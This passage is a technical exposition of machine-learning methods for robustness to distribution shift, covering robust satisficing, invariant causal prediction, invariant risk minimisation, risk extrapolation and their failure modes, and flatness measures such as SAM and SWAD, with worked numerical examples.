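Robust satisficing, a method from operations research, is a natural way to train a model for stability. To satisfice is to settle for a result that is good enough, and Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, ask the user for an acceptable loss $\tau$ in place of a radius. Training then looks for the parameters whose loss exceeds that target as slowly as possible when the distribution moves away from the data:

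$$\min_{\theta,\;k\ge0}\;k\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\tau\;\le\;k\,d(Q,\hat P)\quad\text{for every } Q,$$

where $\hat P$ is the empirical distribution. Long and colleagues call the smallest such $k$ the fragility. The condition covers all distributions, near and far, and allows a larger excess for a larger shift. At $Q=\hat P$ the distance is zero, so the average training loss must be within the target.

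With KL divergence as the distance and $\tau=0.2$, model A has a fragility of about 0.33 and model B has a fragility of 0. A's ratio is largest when the badly served group makes up a third of people. If the target is lowered to 0.18, B no longer qualifies because its average loss exceeds the target. Fragility $k$ also gives a lower bound on stability at every threshold $y$ above the target, since the loss can't reach $y$ until the shift is at least $(y-\tau)/k$. For A at $y=0.35$, the bound is 0.45 and the true value is 0.51.

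Most work on the method uses the Wasserstein distance, which allows the shifted distribution to include cases absent from the training data. Users commonly set the target $\tau$ to $(1+\varepsilon)$ times the lowest average loss achievable on the training data. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the user accepts an average training loss up to 5% above that minimum in exchange for robustness.

Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, prove a guarantee for shifted data, on the assumption that the loss changes by at most $L$ times the distance a case moves. With high probability,

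$$R_Q(\hat\theta)\;\le\;\tau+k_\tau\big(r_n+W(Q,P)\big),$$

where $k_\tau$ is the fragility and $r_n$ is a margin for sampling error. The bound has no cliff edge, unlike the guarantee from DRO, which stops at the boundary of the uncertainty set. Any model with such a loss obeys some bound of this form, with a slope of at most $L$, and satisficing finds the gentlest slope compatible with the target. The margin $r_n$ shrinks slowly when the data have many variables. With ten, halving it takes about a thousand times as many records.

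Satisficing doesn't require a preset shift size, but it can still produce the same model as DRO. For the linear models where Wasserstein DRO amounts to ERM with a penalty $\rho\|\theta\|$, satisficing minimises $\|\theta\|$ among the parameters whose average loss is at most $\tau$. Li, Xu and Zhan show that for every target $\tau$ there is a radius $\rho$ at which DRO returns the same parameters. In this case the only difference is whether the user chooses a target loss or a radius.

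That can still matter in practice. Long and colleagues report better results on fresh data for an investment portfolio and a network of warehouses, and they argue that a target is easier to interpret than a radius. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites studies on well-known datasets in which satisficing generally did better than robust optimisation when both the target and the radius were chosen by cross-validation. But cross-validation trains and tests on different parts of the same data, so it shows which setting copes best with sampling error, not which will cope best with a future shift. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) applies the idea to a seller who sets a revenue target without knowing how demand is distributed.

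Li, Xu and Zhan tested sensitivity to the setting in a small simulation of linear regression under shift. DRO with its best radius and satisficing with its best target gave similar errors. For settings within 15% of the best one, the mean squared error could rise to 0.30 with DRO but stayed around 0.125 with satisficing. The shift suited both methods because they shrink coefficients towards zero, and the true coefficients went from 2.0 and −1.0 in training to 1.8 and −0.9 in testing. If the coefficients had grown by the same amount, the shrinkage would have moved the predictions in the wrong direction.

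## Invariance: relations that hold across environments

In that simulation the coefficients shrank a little between training and testing. In practice the relation between an input and the label can also vanish or change sign, and shrinking its coefficient is then a poor defence. Invariant learning looks for relations that stay the same across environments. It needs training data from at least two, because data from only one can't show which relations vary.

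*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of telling cows from camels in photographs. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. Grass predicts cows well in both countries, but the strength of the link varies, so it may fail in a third. The relation between the animal's shape and the label is the same everywhere. People usually shuffle such collections together before training, which destroys the evidence of which link varies.

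### Four requirements

Write $\Phi(x)$ for the features that a model computes from its inputs. Researchers have used "invariance" for at least four different requirements:

- Same feature distribution: $P_e(\Phi(x))$ is equal in every environment $e$.
- Same conditional distribution: $P_e(y\mid\Phi(x))$ is equal in every environment.
- Same optimal predictor: a single function $w$ of the features minimises the risk $R_e(w\circ\Phi)$ in every environment at once.
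- Equal risk: the model's risk $R_e(\theta)$ is equal in every environment.

Many methods for adapting a model to new data try to match the distribution of features between the old and new data. Krueger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that this can do harm. If the features have the same distribution every year, so do the predictions, and the average predicted risk can't change. In the Boston hospital records, the share of patients with sepsis fell between the earlier and the later period, so the average risk predicted by a model with perfectly matched features would have been wrong in at least one of them.

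If the conditional distribution of the label given the features is the same in every environment, so is the optimal predictor, at least for feature values that occur in every environment. Under squared error or cross-entropy, the best prediction is the mean of the label given the features. For a yes-or-no label such as sepsis, this mean determines the whole conditional distribution, so the two requirements are equivalent if $w$ can be any function. For a continuous label, the optimal predictor can stay the same while the conditional distribution changes, for example when the noise around the mean grows. Equal risk is a separate requirement, because even the best possible model has unequal risks if patients in one ward are harder to predict than those in another.

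### An example with one cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues show these differences with an example that Yu and colleagues repeat in their survey. The label $Y$ has one cause, $X_1$, and one effect, $X_2$:

$$X_1\sim N(0,e^2),\qquad Y=X_1+N(0,e^2),\qquad X_2=Y+N(0,1).$$

Here $N(0,e^2)$ is normal noise with mean zero and variance $e^2$, and $e$ differs between environments. For example, $Y$ could be the severity of an illness, $X_1$ the amount of bacteria in the blood, and $X_2$ the dose that doctors choose after seeing how ill the patient is.

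A linear regression on both variables gives $X_1$ a weight of $1/(e^2+1)$ and $X_2$ a weight of $e^2/(e^2+1)$, so the weight on $X_2$ is 0.5 at $e=1$ and 0.8 at $e=2$. Regression on $X_2$ alone gives a weight that also changes, from 0.67 to 0.89. The optimal predictor from $X_1$ alone has a weight of 1 in every environment, but its risk is $e^2$, which is 1 at $e=1$ and 4 at $e=2$.

| Requirement | What meets it in the example |
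|---|---|
| Same feature distribution | No linear combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$, except zero |
| Same conditional distribution | No choice of features |
| Same optimal predictor | $X_1$ alone, or no features at all |
| Equal risk | The prediction $\hat Y=X_2$, with a risk of 1 everywhere |

In the last row, the error of $\hat Y=X_2$ is the noise in $X_2$, which has a variance of 1 for every value of $e$. So the predictor with equal risks relies entirely on the effect, $X_2$.

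Whether using $X_2$ is a mistake depends on the shift. The predictor fitted at $e=1$ gives both variables a weight of 0.5, and its risk is $0.25e^2+0.25$ as long as only $e$ changes. At $e=2$ its risk is 1.25, compared with 4 for the predictor that uses $X_1$ alone, and at $e=10$ it is about 25, compared with 100. Using $X_2$ is better for every $e$ above about 0.58 and slightly worse below that.

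If the relation of $X_2$ to $Y$ reverses, so that $X_2=-Y+N(0,1)$, the risk of the predictor with equal weights at $e=1$ rises from 0.5 to 3.5, while that of $X_1$ alone stays at 1. If someone sets $X_2$ to a million for every patient, even a small weight on it produces a huge error. Arjovsky and colleagues count all such changes to $X_1$ and $X_2$ as possible environments, and over this set only the predictor $\hat Y=X_1$ has a finite worst-case risk.

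Group DRO, which trains for the worst mixture of the two environments, still uses $X_2$. The environment with $e=2$ has the higher risk, so Group DRO would fit its parameters to that environment and give $X_2$ a weight of 0.8, more than the 0.71 that ERM gives it on the pooled data.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the link between causes and invariance into a statistical procedure. If one changes anything in a system except the label's own mechanism, the distribution of the label given all its direct causes stays the same. This need not hold if some direct causes are missing, or if effects take their place. They assume that some set of inputs $S^*$ predicts the label through the same linear equation in every environment, with noise that is independent of those inputs and always has the same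 distribution. The procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset $S$ of the inputs, fit a linear regression of the label on $S$.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in every environment, and reject $S$ if they are not.
3. Keep only the inputs that appear in every subset that passed.

A variant of the example shows why the last step is necessary. In this variant, the variance of the noise in $Y$ is fixed at 1 and only the variance of $X_1$ changes. The empty subset fails because the spread of $Y$ changes, and $X_2$ alone fails because its weight changes. $X_1$ alone passes, and so do $X_1$ and $X_2$ together, with weights of 0.5 each and an error variance of 0.5 in every environment. An analyst who picked the most accurate surviving subset would use $X_2$, although no environment has yet tested its relation to $Y$. The procedure instead returns $X_1$,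 the only variable in both surviving subsets.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the result contains only members of $S^*$ with a probability of at least 95%. The result can include a variable outside $S^*$ only if the test rejected $S^*$ itself, since otherwise $S^*$ is one of the subsets in the intersection. But the procedure often misses members of $S^*$. With a single environment, for example, there are no differences to detect, so the empty subset passes and the procedure returns nothing.

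Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied much more when other genes were disabled than when none were, which rules out the empty subset. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so YPL273W passes as a possible cause.

The analyst doesn't need to know which variables changed between environments, only that nothing interfered with the label. The analyst can also create environments by splitting one dataset, provided that the splitting variable is not an effect of the label. For example, if the label is a diagnosis, a hospital can split its records by month of admission, but not safely by whether doctors later gave antibiotics, because the diagnosis influences that decision.

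The procedure tests every subset of the inputs, and thirty inputs already have more than a billion subsets. With images, subsets of pixels would also be meaningless as causes. The procedure also requires the noise in $Y$ to have the same distribution in every environment. In the original example this noise has variance $e^2$, which differs between environments, so with enough data the procedure would reject every subset, including the right one.

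### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues dropped the search over subsets. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), learns the features $\Phi$ and requires only the same optimal predictor on top of them:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R_e(\,\cdot\,\circ\Phi)\text{ in every training environment } e.$$

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) states the same constraint. The constraint is hard to enforce because checking it for one choice of features means solving a separate training problem in each environment. Replacing it with a penalty on the distances between the best predictors for each environment fails in the $X_1$–$X_2$ example. If the features contain $X_2$ multiplied by a tiny number, regression compensates with a huge weight, so the penalty jumps as soon as that number differs from zero.

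IRM in practice therefore fixes $w$ at the number 1 and lets $\Phi$ produce the whole prediction. The training objective, called IRMv1, is

$$\min_\Phi\;\sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2_{\,w=1}\Big].$$

The gradient shows how multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above 1 would change the risk in environment $e$. If it is zero in every environment, scaling the predictions up or down would not lower the risk in any of them. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this condition relative to the average loss.

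In the example with $e=1$ and $e=2$, ERM on the pooled data arrives at $0.29X_1+0.71X_2$. The gradient is $+0.61$ in one environment and $-0.61$ in the other, so larger predictions would help at $e=2$ and hurt at $e=1$. The two cancel in the average, which is why ERM stops there, but their squares add up to 0.75. For a general linear predictor $aX_1+bX_2$, the gradient is zero when

$$e^2\big[(a+b)^2-(a+b)+b^2-b\big]+b^2=0.$$

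For this to hold at two values of $e$, both $b^2$ and the bracket must be zero. That leaves only $\hat Y=X_1$ and $\hat Y=0$, and the loss term rules out the second.

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all other environments if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. With $d$ inputs and features of rank $r$ (features that keep $r$ independent directions), the number of training environments must exceed $d-r+d/r$. For ten inputs and a rank of five, this means at least eight environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call this requirement pessimistic because two environments sufficed in many of their experiments. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the guarantee covers only linear features with a linear predictor on top.

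#### Coloured digits

The main experiment with neural networks used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled the digits 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that no model could exceed 75% accuracy using shape alone. They coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

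ERM reached an accuracy of 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, and a network given only grey images reached 73.5% and 73.0%. So IRM removed most of the reliance on colour, although no one had specified colour as the spurious feature. The task is close to ideal for the method because only the strength of one spurious feature changes between environments.

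### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues require equal risk instead. Their starting point is Group DRO, which only mixes its environments and so can't get from hospitals with mean ages of 50 and 60 to a mean age of 62. Weights of $-0.2$ and $1.2$ on the two hospitals do give 62. Their method, minimax risk extrapolation, allows such negative weights down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$:

$$\max_{\sum_e\lambda_e=1,\;\lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}\;\sum_e\lambda_e R_e(\theta).$$

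With risks of 0.2 at the younger hospital and 0.3 at the older one, this gives $1.2\times0.3-0.2\times0.2=0.32$, the risk if the trend continued. At $\lambda_{\min}=0$ the method is Group DRO. As $\lambda_{\min}$ falls, the method penalises differences between risks more heavily, until only models with equal risks are acceptable. The weighted combination doesn't always describe a real population, because negative weights can give some patients a negative probability.

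A simpler version adds the variance of the risks to the loss. In the form given by *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), the objective is

$$\sum_e R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big),$$

which is easier to optimise. Training can now raise the risk in the environment where the model does best, to bring it closer to the others. On coloured digits, Krueger and colleagues found that this was necessary. The penalty that gave the lowest worst-case risk over the two training environments, which Group DRO would prefer, was still too weak to stop the network from using colour.

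They prove that equal risks can be enough to identify causes under suitable conditions, and they report better results than IRM when the input distribution also shifts. IRM doesn't help under pure covariate shift, since every relation is then already invariant. But they note that their method can't distinguish a model that fits badly in one environment from an environment with noisier labels. In the $X_1$–$X_2$ example, the noise in $Y$ differs across environments, and a strong variance penalty leads to $\hat Y=X_2$.

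### Penalties as measures of a finished model

A developer can compute each of these quantities for a model that someone else has trained, by any method, as long as the training data carry environment labels. Invariant causal prediction supplies a test: do the model's errors have the same mean and spread in every environment? IRM supplies the squared gradients and risk extrapolation the variance of the risks. Applied to three predictors in the example, with $e=1$ and $e=2$, they give:

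| Predictor | Risk at $e=1$ | Risk at $e=2$ | IRM penalty | Variance of risks | Risk at $e=1$ after $X_2$ reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.29X_1+0.71X_2$ (ERM) | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.015 | 5.5 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2.25 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 |

The IRM penalty and the variance of risks rank the predictors in opposite orders. The IRM penalty's ranking is correct for the reversal, and the variance of risks would be badly misleading. In other data the variance of risks can be the better guide, so a developer has to decide whether differences in risk between environments reflect unequal noise or a relation that changes.

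With either measure, a model that ignores its inputs can have a low penalty, so the penalty means little without the average loss. Squaring a noisy gradient also inflates the penalty when there are few records per environment. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by computing the gradient on two separate batches from the same environment and multiplying the results, so that the noise averages out.

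### When the environments have no labels

Many datasets pool cases from different sources without recording which source each case came from. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start from an ordinary model trained on the pooled data. They then search for a division of the data into environments that maximises the model's IRM penalty, and train an invariant model on those environments. If the ordinary model relies on colour, the division will roughly separate the images whose colour agrees with the label from the rest. The relation between colour and label then differs sharply between the two environments, so the invariant model learns to ignore colour.

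*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) alternates between grouping the data by how the unstable features relate to the label and using those groups to revise which features count as unstable.

Both methods depend on which mistakes the first model makes. If that model already relies on the shape of the digits, splitting the data by its errors mostly separates clearly written, correctly labelled digits from unclear or mislabelled ones, and shape will appear to be the unstable feature. Splitting by errors also uses the label, which breaks the condition that Peters and colleagues set for splitting a dataset. Other methods therefore infer environments from auxiliary information, such as when or where the data were recorded.

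### Where the guarantees fail

#### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses IRM in a model with several stable and several spurious features. In the linear case, IRM avoids the spurious features if there are more environments than spurious features, but with fewer environments it can prefer a predictor that uses them. For example, suppose two laboratory values average 1 and 3 among patients with sepsis in one year, and 3 and 1 in the next, with the signs reversed for patients without sepsis. Each value's relation to sepsis changes, but their sum averages 4 among patients with sepsis in both years. The sum passes every test of invariance and improves the predictions, so IRM will include it. A third year with averages of 2 and 3 would show that the sum is unstable too, because it would then average 5. A hospital with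 ten years of records and hundreds of columns could easily have more unstable columns than years.

Their result for nonlinear models is worse for IRM. They construct a predictor that uses the stable features for nearly all cases like those in training and the spurious features elsewhere. Its penalty is close to zero because the penalty averages over training cases, and hardly any of them fall where the predictor uses the spurious features. In environments far enough from the training ones, it does no better than ERM. To the extent that real networks resemble this construction, IRM does not protect against the large shifts people would want it for.

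#### The gap between IRM and its penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a predictor without true invariance could satisfy both terms of IRMv1. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath et al., 2021) showed that one can, even with unlimited data and two binary features.

In a simple example, the label and both features are each $+1$ or $-1$. $X_1$ agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, while $X_2$ agrees 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. With squared error, the best predictor from $X_1$ alone is $0.8X_1$, and its risk is always 0.36. The predictor $0.625X_1+0.331X_2$ also has an IRM penalty of zero in every environment, and its risks in the two training environments are lower, at 0.24 and 0.30. Its IRMv1 objective is therefore lower than that of $0.8X_1$ for any $\lambda$. If $X_2$ agrees with the label only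 10% of the time in deployment, this predictor's risk rises to 0.76.

The penalty misses this because it tests only whether rescaling all the predictions together would help, not whether each prediction is right on average, which the full IRM constraint would require if $w$ could be any function. The sign of the prediction still follows $X_1$ and the error rate stays at 10%, but the predicted probabilities would mislead a hospital that acts on them. No such extra solution exists if $X_1$ agrees with the label only 75% of the time, as it did for the coloured digits, so the original experiment could not have revealed the problem.

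#### Networks that fit every example

A network that predicts every training label correctly and with high confidence has a loss near zero in every training environment, so its risks are nearly equal and its gradients are close to zero, whatever features it uses. Group DRO has the same difficulty with networks that fit all their training data.

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2023), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved a stronger result for a linear model with many inputs. Any classifier that separates all the training data with a sufficient margin must violate invariance on new data, although another method can learn an invariant classifier from the same data. The problem therefore comes from fitting all the training data, and no better penalty on the training loss would solve it. Their remedy is to fit classifiers on one part of the data and use the rest to choose a combination of them that satisfies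 the invariance condition. For the same reason, a developer measuring invariance should compute the penalties on held-out records from each environment.

#### Coarse requirements

An optimum shared across environments may be weak evidence that features are stable, because unstable features can sometimes share one too. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied an objective that arranges the features of each class along separate directions. They added an invariance condition that the same coding rule be optimal in every training environment, and proved that features based only on an unstable input can meet it exactly. When the correlation between that input and the class reverses, the resulting classifier gets almost every case wrong.

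A similar problem arises with error rates. If the background agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, "follow the background" is the best background-based rule in both. The environments differ only when the model must predict probabilities, because the correct values are 90% and 80%. These results concern the coding objective, so they don't refute IRM itself.

### Repairs and the strength of the penalty

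Several proposals change how IRM enforces its constraint. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* gives each environment its own classifier on shared features, averages the classifiers, and looks for a point where no environment can lower its risk by changing only its own classifier. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* extends IRM to nonlinear relations using tools from causal modelling.

In *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give more weight to hard cases within each environment, much as DRO does, and compute the IRM-type penalty on the same weighted data. Without the weights, a few patients who contradict the spurious relation would hardly affect the mean gradient of their environment. In the hardest of three simulations, the spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% and 99.9% of training cases but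 in at most 20% of test cases. Accuracy in the worst group was 68.4%, compared with 60.5% when the weights applied to the prediction loss but not to the penalty. In the easiest simulation the gain was 3.2 points. The stable feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, so the 68.4% could still be improved.

Developers also have to choose how strong to make the penalty. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, derive what happens to a feature's weight in a small model as the penalty grows. They borrow the mathematics from the physics of magnets, where magnetisation disappears at a definite temperature. Let $a$ be how well the feature predicts the label, $\gamma$ how much it varies between environments, $\mu$ the strength of the ordinary penalty on parameters, and $m$ the curvature of the loss. The size of the learned weight is

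$$\frac{\max\!\big(0,\;|a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}.$$

Here $\lambda_2$ is the strength of a penalty that grows with the square of the model's parameters when they are small, and $\lambda_4$ is the strength of a penalty that grows with their fourth power.

With $\mu=0.1$ and $m=1$, a shortcut with $a=0.6$ and $\gamma=1$ has a weight of 0.5 when neither penalty is applied. The squared penalty removes it completely at $\lambda_2=3.5$. The fourth-power penalty reduces its weight to 0.05 at $\lambda_4=9$ but never to zero. The squared penalty doesn't remove a stable feature with $a=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.1$ until $\lambda_2=24$, so only the stable feature remains between $\lambda_2=3.5$ and $\lambda_2=24$. However, its weight has already fallen from 0.40 to 0.29 by $\lambda_2=3.5$.

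This analysis predicts that methods that match average features across environments remove shortcuts at a finite penalty strength, while Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients, only shrinks them. Experiments with small networks and a version of MNIST agreed with these predictions, but the researchers had set how the features varied between environments. They point out that a finite number of training environments doesn't uniquely determine this variation.

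### Reasoning in language models

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, apply the idea to training a small language model on worked solutions from a larger one. Such a model may learn to solve problems about money and fail on the same arithmetic in a question about drug doses. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4.5 extract the logical structure of each problem and rewrite it in four settings: mathematics, medicine, law and science. The settings serve as environments, and one training step works as follows:

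1. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for the four versions of a problem.
2. For each parameter, compute the mean of the four gradients and their variance $V$.
3. Multiply the mean by $e^{-\tau V}$, with $\tau=0.5$, and update the parameter with the result.

A parameter gets its full update if the versions agree on it, and 37% of that update if its variance is 2. A further step compresses the result, because the method trains only a small set of added parameters. If one set of parameters is optimal in all four settings, all four gradients are zero there, so the method is related to the requirement that the settings share an optimal predictor.

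With LLaMA-2-7B as the small model, accuracy on problems unlike those in training was 79.4% on one benchmark, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 73.2% for the best other method. Training took twice as long per pass through the data as ordinary fine-tuning of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues also report that the small model's internal representations of the four versions were more alike. This is closer to showing that features are the same than that a relation is invariant, and a model that represented every problem identically would score perfectly. The environments were created by deliberately rewriting problems to vary the setting while keeping the logic fixed, and few developers have data so well suited to the method.

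### Do causal features transfer better?

All these methods assume that avoiding unstable features is worth the loss in accuracy. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this assumption on 16 prediction tasks using tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, the study selected the inputs that plausibly cause the outcome, trained models on either those inputs or all inputs, and tested each model in the original domain and in another one.

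In every task, models with all the inputs were more accurate in both domains. Their accuracy also didn't fall further from one domain to the other. Training methods designed for invariance did no better than standard models that used the causal inputs. Since hospital records are also tables, this is probably the most relevant evidence for the hospital in December, and it is a reason against dropping inputs only because they are effects of the disease.

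Peters and colleagues guarantee invariance only for the complete set of direct causes, and a table of survey answers or laboratory values rarely contains all of them. If an important cause is missing, the relation between the recorded causes and the label can change across environments without contradicting the theory. An effect of the label may then carry information about the missing cause. Krueger and colleagues also observe that non-causal relations can still be invariant over the shifts that matter.

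The size of the shift matters as well, as it did for $X_2$. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, gives an example with two binary inputs, one stable and one spurious. The stable input is right 77.5% of the time everywhere, and the spurious one is right 90% of the time in training. With enough data, a logistic model with the usual penalty on its weights will follow the spurious input. If that input is right 85% of the time in deployment, the model's error rate is 15%, still lower than the 22.5% of a model that follows the stable input. If it is right only 35% of the time, the same trained model has an error rate of 65%. The shifts between Nastl and Hardt's domains seem to have been mostly of the milder kind, and their results don't show what happens after a reversal.

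## Flatness: how fast the loss rises when the parameters move

Developers can measure flatness with only the trained model and one pooled dataset, whereas they need training data from several environments to look for invariance. They change the parameters slightly and measure how much the average training loss rises. The loss barely rises in a flat region but rises steeply in a sharp one.

The usual argument for flat regions is that new data move the minimum of the loss away from the one found in training, and this raises the trained model's loss less where the loss is flat. Suppose a model has one parameter $w$ and its loss near the minimum is $\frac12kw^2$, where $k$ is the curvature. If new data move the minimum by 0.1, the trained model's loss rises by 0.01 when $k=2$ and by 1 when $k=200$. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, conjecture that flatness matters even more under distribution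 shift, because the loss function then changes more.

### Measures of flatness

Let $L(\theta)$ be the average training loss. The best-known measure of sharpness is the largest increase in the loss within a radius $\rho$:

$$S_\rho(\theta)=\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\epsilon)-L(\theta).$$

Gradient norm aware minimisation (GAM), a training method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the steepest slope in the same neighbourhood:

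$$\rho\,\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\|\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon)\|.$$

The loss can't rise by more than the distance times the steepest slope, so this number is never smaller than $S_\rho$. It is also large where the loss goes up and down within the neighbourhood without getting very high, whereas $S_\rho$ is small there.

Two other measures come from the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, adds up the curvatures in $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. Within a small radius $\rho$ of a minimum, the loss increases by at most about $\frac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$, while the average increase over random steps of length $\rho$ is about $\rho^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/(2d)$. In a network with millions of parameters, a single very sharply curved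 direction can therefore determine $S_\rho$ but hardly affect the average.

A model with two parameters is enough to compare the measures. It predicts $w_1w_2x$, and the only training record has $x=1$ and $y=1$, so the loss is $(w_1w_2-1)^2$. Every point with $w_1w_2=1$ is a minimum, and together these points form the floor of a curved valley. At any of them the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2w_2^2&2\\2&2w_1^2\end{pmatrix},$$

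with a trace of $2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. One eigenvalue is zero, for movement along the valley, and the other equals the trace. With $\rho=0.1$, two of the minima compare as follows:

| Measure | At $(1,\,1)$ | At $(10,\,0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 4 | 200 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 4 | 200 |
| Largest loss increase | 0.021 | 1.0 |
| $\rho$ times the largest gradient norm | 0.044 | 2.0 |

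### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a model to have a low loss everywhere within the radius:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

Finding the exact worst point nearby would be too slow, so SAM approximates it by going straight uphill. One step works like this:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ at the current parameters $\theta$.
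2. Climb to $\theta+\rho\,g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Return to $\theta$ and take the step with the gradient from the higher point.

In the two-parameter example with $\rho=0.1$, suppose the model starts at $(10,\,0.11)$, just off the valley floor, where the gradient is $(0.022,\,2)$. SAM climbs to about $(10.001,\,0.21)$ and uses the gradient there, $(0.46,\,22)$, so it lowers $w_1$ more than ordinary training would, both in absolute terms and relative to the change in $w_2$. At $(10,\,0.09)$, on the other side of the valley, the ordinary gradient is $(-0.018,\,-2)$, so an ordinary step would raise $w_1$ a little. SAM's gradient is $(0.022,\,-22)$, which still lowers $w_1$. Such steps push the model along the valley towards $(1,\,1)$, although the loss is zero everywhere on the valley floor.

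Each step needs two gradients, which roughly doubles the cost of training. Some variants save time by doing the climb only every few steps.

### Averaging weights

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) is designed to find the middle of a flat region. It continues training with a high or cyclical learning rate, so the parameters keep moving around a region of low loss instead of settling. It stores a copy of the parameters every few passes through the data and averages the copies at the end. On one image dataset, Cha and colleagues found that ordinary training ended near the edge of a flat region, and that the average of several points from the same run lay near its centre.

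They saw two problems with using SWA for training on several domains. It usually averages fewer than ten copies, which is few for a network with 23 million parameters. And on small datasets the later copies may already be overfitted. Their own version, SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely), works as follows:

1. Set aside 20% of the images from the training domains for validation.
2. Start averaging when the validation loss first stops falling.
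3. Include the parameters from every single training step in the average.
4. Stop when the validation loss has stayed above a set multiple of its starting level, usually 1.3, for several checks in a row.

Averaging works only if the copies are close together or lie in the same low region. In the two-parameter example, the average of the minima $(1.1,\,0.91)$ and $(0.91,\,1.1)$ has a loss below 0.0002. The average of $(10,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,10)$ is $(5.05,\,5.05)$, with a loss of about 600, although both minima make perfect predictions.

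### One function, many degrees of sharpness

The minima $(1,\,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ compute the same function, since both predict $x$ for every input $x$, but the Hessian trace is 50 times as large at the second. Dinh and colleagues raised this objection to flatness in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017), and it applies to most networks in use. Many of them use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 doesn't change any output.

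Two models that agree on every input have the same risk under $P$ and under every shifted distribution $Q$, even if one is sharper than the other. So neither the Hessian trace nor any other measure in the table can determine a model's risk on next year's patients. Someone could make the hospital's best model look as sharp as they liked without changing its predictions, and it would still be the best model.

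The landscape argument fails here because rescaling also changes how far the minimum moves. Suppose the correct answer at $x=1$ changes from 1 to 1.1. The nearest new minimum is 0.069 away from $(1,\,1)$ but only 0.010 away from $(10,\,0.1)$. The higher curvature and the shorter distance cancel out, so both models have a loss of 0.01.

Flatness can still correlate with performance among networks that start from similar weights and are trained similarly, because such networks rarely differ as much in scale as these two minima. Comparing flatness is much less reliable between models with different architectures, learning rates or weight penalties, and developers often have to compare such models.

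### Measures corrected for scale

Several newer measures consider each change relative to the size of the weight. Adaptive versions of SAM let large weights move further than small ones. If every weight may change by up to 10%, the loss in the example rises to at most $(1.1\times1.1-1)^2=0.044$ from either minimum. Relative flatness (Petzka et al., 2021) multiplies the curvature of one layer by the products of its weights. For $w_1$ this gives $w_1^2\times2w_2^2$, which is 2 at both minima.

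The Fisher–Rao norm multiplies each weight by the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight and adds up the products. Dividing a weight by 10 makes its derivative 10 times as large, so the product stays the same.

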